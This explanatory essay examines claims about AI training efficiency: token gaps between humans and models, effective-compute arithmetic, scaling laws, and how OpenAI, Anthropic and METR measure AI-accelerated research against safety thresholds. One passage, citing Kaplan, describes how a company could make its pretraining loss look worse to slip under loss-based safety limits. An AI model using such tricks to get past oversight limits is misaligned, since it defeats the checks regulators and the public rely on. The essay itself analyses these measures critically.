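Some claims of faster learning compare AI models with people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people need close to a million times less text than leading models do. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour would take in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio of a model's training tokens to a person's is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 2.5 million for one trained on 500 trillion. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer reports 33 trillion training tokens, it is 165,000.

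This ratio counts only tokens, not operations, time or money. It also isn't an efficiency gain in the usual sense, because the person and the model end up with different abilities. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer specialist questions in most fields, while an 18-year-old can do many things that the model cannot. Nobody knows how few tokens a model would need to learn only what an 18-year-old knows.

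One objection is that evolution has already done much of the training. Patel replies that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the parameters of a trained model, which take up terabytes. The genome actually fits into 0.75 gigabytes, since it has 3 billion letters with four possible values each. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on a trained network in detail. But Patel accepts that it could have found a very good learning method, which takes much less space to store than what someone learns with it. Whether to count evolution's search for that method is the same choice as whether to count a laboratory's experiments when judging a training recipe.

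Another objection is that people also learn from their senses. Patel estimates that sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 30 to 300 billion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is only about 100 to 1,000 times larger. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, although they receive much less sensory data. This is strong evidence that people do not need the full volume of sights or sounds, but it does not show that language alone would be enough, because these people still have their other senses and can learn by acting and seeing or feeling the result.

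Size may also help to explain the gap, because larger models need less text to reach the same loss. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion connections with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Patel then uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that even an infinitely large model would need only about 10 times less text. In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term and the token term are nearly equal. Removing the parameter term lets the token term grow by a factor of 1 + β/α, so the text can shrink by

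(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 2.05^2.73 = 7.1

Patel's factor is therefore about right for a compute-optimal model, but developers train most current models on far more text than is compute-optimal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, for which the formula gives a parameter term of 0.092 and a token term of 0.024. A model with 100 trillion parameters could reach the same loss on about 66 times less text, or 500 billion tokens, which is still 2,500 times what a person hears and reads. This saving is several times larger than Patel's figure. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, but it supports Patel's conclusion that size alone does not close the gap.

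Another objection is that a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already has 16 years of experience, so the fair comparison is with a trained model given a new task. Such a model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. People also rely heavily on earlier knowledge. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) hid the visual cues in a simple video game, players took more than 20 minutes to finish it, instead of less than two.

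Patel replies that trained models still learn new skills inefficiently. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student might practise a problem once or twice. Patel's argument is a good one for lasting skills, because what a model learns from a prompt does not change its parameters. But the amount of data companies buy is not the minimum a model needs, because they want the best product for their money, and more examples may be cheaper than a method that learns from fewer.

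People clearly need far less text than current models, probably by a factor of thousands even after allowing for size. A factor of a million is near the top of the range and depends on counting only language. Even a large gap in tokens may matter little financially, as Patel points out, because a company can spread the cost of training one model over billions of uses, while each person has to learn separately.

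### A checklist for claims of faster learning

1. Find out whether the multiplier refers to steps, tokens, operations, clock time or money, and calculate the others where the source gives batch size, time per step and number of chips.
2. Check that both methods reached the same result on the same test. Compare losses only if the text and tokenizer are the same.
3. Convert the multiplier back into a difference in loss. If the difference is only a few percent of the reducible loss, look for evidence that better settings for the old method could not produce it.
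4. Compare how many trial runs each method received, and whether each had its own learning rate.
5. Make sure that both runs finished their learning-rate schedules and that the researchers repeated them with different random starting points.
6. Look for results at several model sizes, including one close to the size that matters. If the gain changes steadily with size, do not use the average.
7. Add any work that the count leaves out, such as selecting text, running a teacher model or computing slower steps.

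## Turning an efficiency gain into effective compute

If a developer uses 5 times as much training compute as a year ago, and its new methods have an efficiency gain of 3, its effective compute has grown 15-fold:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain = 5 × 3 = 15

A factor of 15 means that last year's method would need 15 times last year's compute to produce an equally good model. The new run uses 5 times last year's compute, so testing this directly would require training with last year's method on 3 times the compute of the new run. If the new run was the largest the developer could do, and its available compute grows fivefold a year, it would have to wait about eight months to run the test, and by then it would have better uses for its chips. Testing two years of progress at the same rate would require 9 times the compute of the newest run.

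A test at the old scale takes less compute. The developer trains a model with the new method, using a third of the compute of an existing older model, and checks whether the two perform equally well. If they do, this confirms the efficiency gain for models of that size, but the gain may differ for larger ones. To get a figure for the new scale, the developer has to fit a scaling law to runs of the old method and extrapolate it, so effective compute at the frontier is normally calculated rather than measured.

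### Forecasts and policies built on effective compute

Forecasters usually add orders of magnitude instead of multiplying factors. A factor of 5 is 0.70 orders of magnitude and a factor of 3 is 0.48, so effective compute in the example grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this method in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that compute and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a tenfold increase each year and a 10,000-fold increase over four years. He then assumed that the next several orders of magnitude will improve models about as much as the last several did.

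The efficiency term is so uncertain that it can dominate the result. Anson Ho's best guess for software progress has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years at the lower limit and 3.9-billion-fold at the upper.

The scenario forecast AI 2027 adds a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research on algorithms, and applies it to the exponent. If efficiency normally triples each year, doubling the speed of research raises the yearly gain to 3², or 9-fold, and effective compute grows 45-fold instead of 15-fold. The multiplier therefore also magnifies any error in the original rate.

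Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At a growth rate of 15 times a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months. Anthropic also informally estimated that better post-training was worth another factor of 3 a year, though nobody had measured this. Including that factor would shorten the interval between tests to 4.4 months.

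Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version of the policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold for the speed of progress. Anthropic crosses it when capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than more compute or other inputs. Deciding whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold requires measuring capability over time, not estimating effective compute.

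Some laws still use physical compute, which has become a poor guide to a model's capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover the same level of capability for about two more years if software progress is 3 times a year, but for only one more year if it is 10 times a year.

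### The same models measured against two older methods

A figure for effective compute has a definite meaning only when its author names the older method used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same dense Transformer (one that uses all its parameters on each token) every year and only increases the compute. The method shows no improvement over the previous year's Transformer, but it appears to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this apparent improvement at about 63% a year.

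Their fitted curves for small models give nearly the same figure. The efficiency gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.328, and they take compute for notable models to be growing 4.1 times a year:

4.1^0.328 = 1.59

That is 59% a year, without any new invention. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.1 × 1.59, or 6.5, a year if the LSTM is the older method, but only 4.1 a year if the Transformer is the older method. After six years, effective compute for the same models has grown by a factor of about 76,000 in the first case and 4,750 in the second.

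Both totals are arithmetically correct. The larger one estimates how much compute an LSTM would need to match the latest Transformer, which matters little to a developer who would never train an LSTM. The distinction is important when a forecaster extends the 59% rate into a period when compute stops growing, because in this example the rate would immediately drop to zero.

### When more compute for the old method is no substitute

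The definition of effective compute assumes that the old method would match the new one's performance if given enough compute. Reasoning models make this doubtful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

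GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of what more pretraining could have done instead of reinforcement learning. Its loss was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, and it scored 137, 10 points higher than GPT-4o. If scores kept rising at that rate as loss fell, a model without o3's reinforcement learning would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. OpenAI reached losses that low only in 2026, with newer pretraining methods. Scores might also level off before loss gets that low, since a model that answers immediately may fail on long problems whatever its size. In that case, no amount of pretraining compute would be enough to match o3, and o3's effective compute would have no finite value.

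Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of performance that the old method can also reach, but the gain does not extend to higher levels. If only the student's own training run counts, DistilBERT's 33-fold efficiency gain makes its effective compute about equal to BERT's. A student that learns by imitating BERT is unlikely to become much better than BERT, even though the formula implies that DistilBERT with ten times the compute would match a BERT with ten times the compute. Forecasts of how good the best models will become should therefore leave such gains out.

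The efficiency gain also depends on the test used to measure it. In the experiment that selected web pages resembling test questions, described in the section on retraining, the gain was 1.8 on WinoGrande and 10.4 on ARC-Easy. With five times the compute, the same training run would have 9 times the effective compute on WinoGrande and 52 times on ARC-Easy.

Gains on different tests also do not compound. If new methods triple efficiency on mathematics one year and on programming the next, multiplying the gains suggests a ninefold improvement, although efficiency has only tripled on each subject. Broad capability indexes reduce this problem but still depend on the choice of tests. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indexes, for example, have shown different recent trends. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent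 tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

### Davidson's proposal to retrain at last year's compute

The comparison with LSTMs shows that a distant baseline can badly distort estimates of the rate of progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies probably avoid most of this distortion because they compare each new method with the previous year's. Davidson is guessing about the companies' private practice and illustrates the argument with invented numbers.

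Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 method that this method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

Some of that gain may exist only because the company tripled its compute. To find out how much, the company can use the 2026 method to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. If the 2025 method would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

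| Compute for the 2026 method (FLOP) | Compute for the 2025 method to match it | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is 76% of 3.3, so in this example about a quarter of the measured progress depended on the increase in compute.

The distortion stays limited because the baseline changes each year. In 2027, the company would compare its newest method with the 2026 one, which already contains the 2026 improvements. If those improvements become more valuable with more compute, both methods benefit. With a fixed baseline such as the LSTM, the added benefit counts as new progress every year.

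In Davidson's other invented example, a mixture of experts has an efficiency gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the gain grows by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute between those points, tripling compute raises it by only 13%, while a thousandfold increase more than doubles it. A yearly comparison includes the smaller increase, and a comparison over many years may include the larger one.

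Retraining at last year's compute would replace these guesses with a measurement. In the example, this takes a third as much compute as the new model, which is a lot but possible for a company that already uses most of its research compute on things other than final runs. The company would have to choose the number of parameters, the amount of text and the learning-rate schedule again for the smaller amount of compute, or the new method would look worse than it is. It would also have to decide whether the smaller model may learn from synthetic text written by larger 2026 models, which would bring some of the extra compute back into the comparison. Davidson calls on companies to publish such results, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the correction is a quarter, as in the example, or much more.

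### The dispute over self-accelerating research

The size of the correction matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, many of which depend on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

An explosion requires r to be greater than 1. If chips are the fixed input, the efficiency rate in this formula should be the rate at constant compute, which Davidson's retraining test would measure.

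Suppose research inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, Tadepalli's estimate for research staff. The table shows r for two rates of software progress, before and after reducing the growth rate by the same share as in Davidson's example.

| Measured software progress | r before correction | r after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 10 times a year | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Davidson concludes that scale-dependent methods are only slight evidence against an explosion. The table supports this if software progress is close to 10x a year. At 3x a year, the same correction moves r below the threshold.

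In the Epoch AI essay, Ho takes the compute bottleneck more seriously. If a few methods that improve with scale account for most past progress, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might struggle to keep up the pace, however many ideas they have. Ho also thinks that earlier analyses used too low a rate of software progress, about 3x a year, so they understated the chance of an explosion. These two considerations work in opposite directions, and Ho does not know which matters more. He calls the evidence for the bottleneck shaky and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around it.

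Recent progress gives some support to Davidson. Ho acknowledges that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs of less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But those runs relied on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which also use compute. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Small final runs therefore do not show that progress would continue if a company's total compute stopped growing.

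### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on their own progress, but AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they disagree on the unit and on when to slow down. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models and proposed using loss to set shared safety limits. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

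In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed Anthropic's losses in return. Kaplan, who is also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, values loss as a research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it has serious drawbacks as a limit, above all that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 reports from both companies' charts, show why. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

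| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

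A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures are also on different scales. OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, and results depend on the text and tokenizer, so GPT-6.2 Astra's higher loss does not mean it predicts text worse than a Claude model. The capability scores are more comparable, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

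Converting loss into effective compute requires a scaling law for the same text, and neither the exponent nor the irreducible loss is known here. Loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and no irreducible loss, this drop would represent about 6 times the effective compute. If half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss was irreducible, it would represent about 47 times. Publishing the scaling law along with the losses would remove most of this uncertainty.

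A company could also easily make its loss look worse, which matters if limits are set on loss. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished model could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers would not notice. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

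In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's pretraining losses. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most progress in those years came from post-training. Any return to better pretraining would look large next to a rate so close to zero. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at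 once. This explanation fits the timing well, and it would make the fast decline partly a one-time catch-up. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test text is small, so part of the change could be a measurement artefact.

### Measures of research speed

Both companies also publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In September 2026, Anthropic added regular measures of its compute allocation, its oversight of AI agents and the share of its research that AI performs.

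OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. Code and experiments are inputs to research, so doubling them doesn't double the number of good ideas or the efficiency of the next model. A second OpenAI post with the same title, from November, also covers researchers' time, the cost of agents compared with human labour, and a capability index.

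The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to confidential information. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

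Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own policy. Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. The central estimate supports this, but the lower end of the interval is well below a doubling.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up, it is odd that OpenAI's models did not speed up again. Anthropic's speed-up could instead be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR could then be right about the rate of progress but wrong about the cause,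 and the cause matters under Anthropic's policy.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can recalculate rates from published figures. On Anthropic's index, scores rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), then by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), or 1.4 times the earlier rate. That ratio is within METR's interval, but the test is weak because it uses only three models, divides the period at a different date and leaves out everything after June 2026. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores, because they have no access to Anthropic's unreleased models or the private text on which the companies measure loss.

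Independent researchers can test public models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. No fixed ratio converts task length into effective compute, so a tenfold increase in task length does not imply a tenfold increase in effective compute.

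The same forecast can look too slow or too fast depending on what is measured. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate, and finds that the scenario's figures are more than 100 times too high. Both could be right, because the first comparison is about the speed of research and the second is about how reliably AI does everyday work.

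Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's, according to 机器之心. These evaluators could check losses, compute and unreleased models, and confirm whether a company had retrained a model with a new method at last year's compute. How much the public learns would still depend on what the companies let the evaluators publish. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
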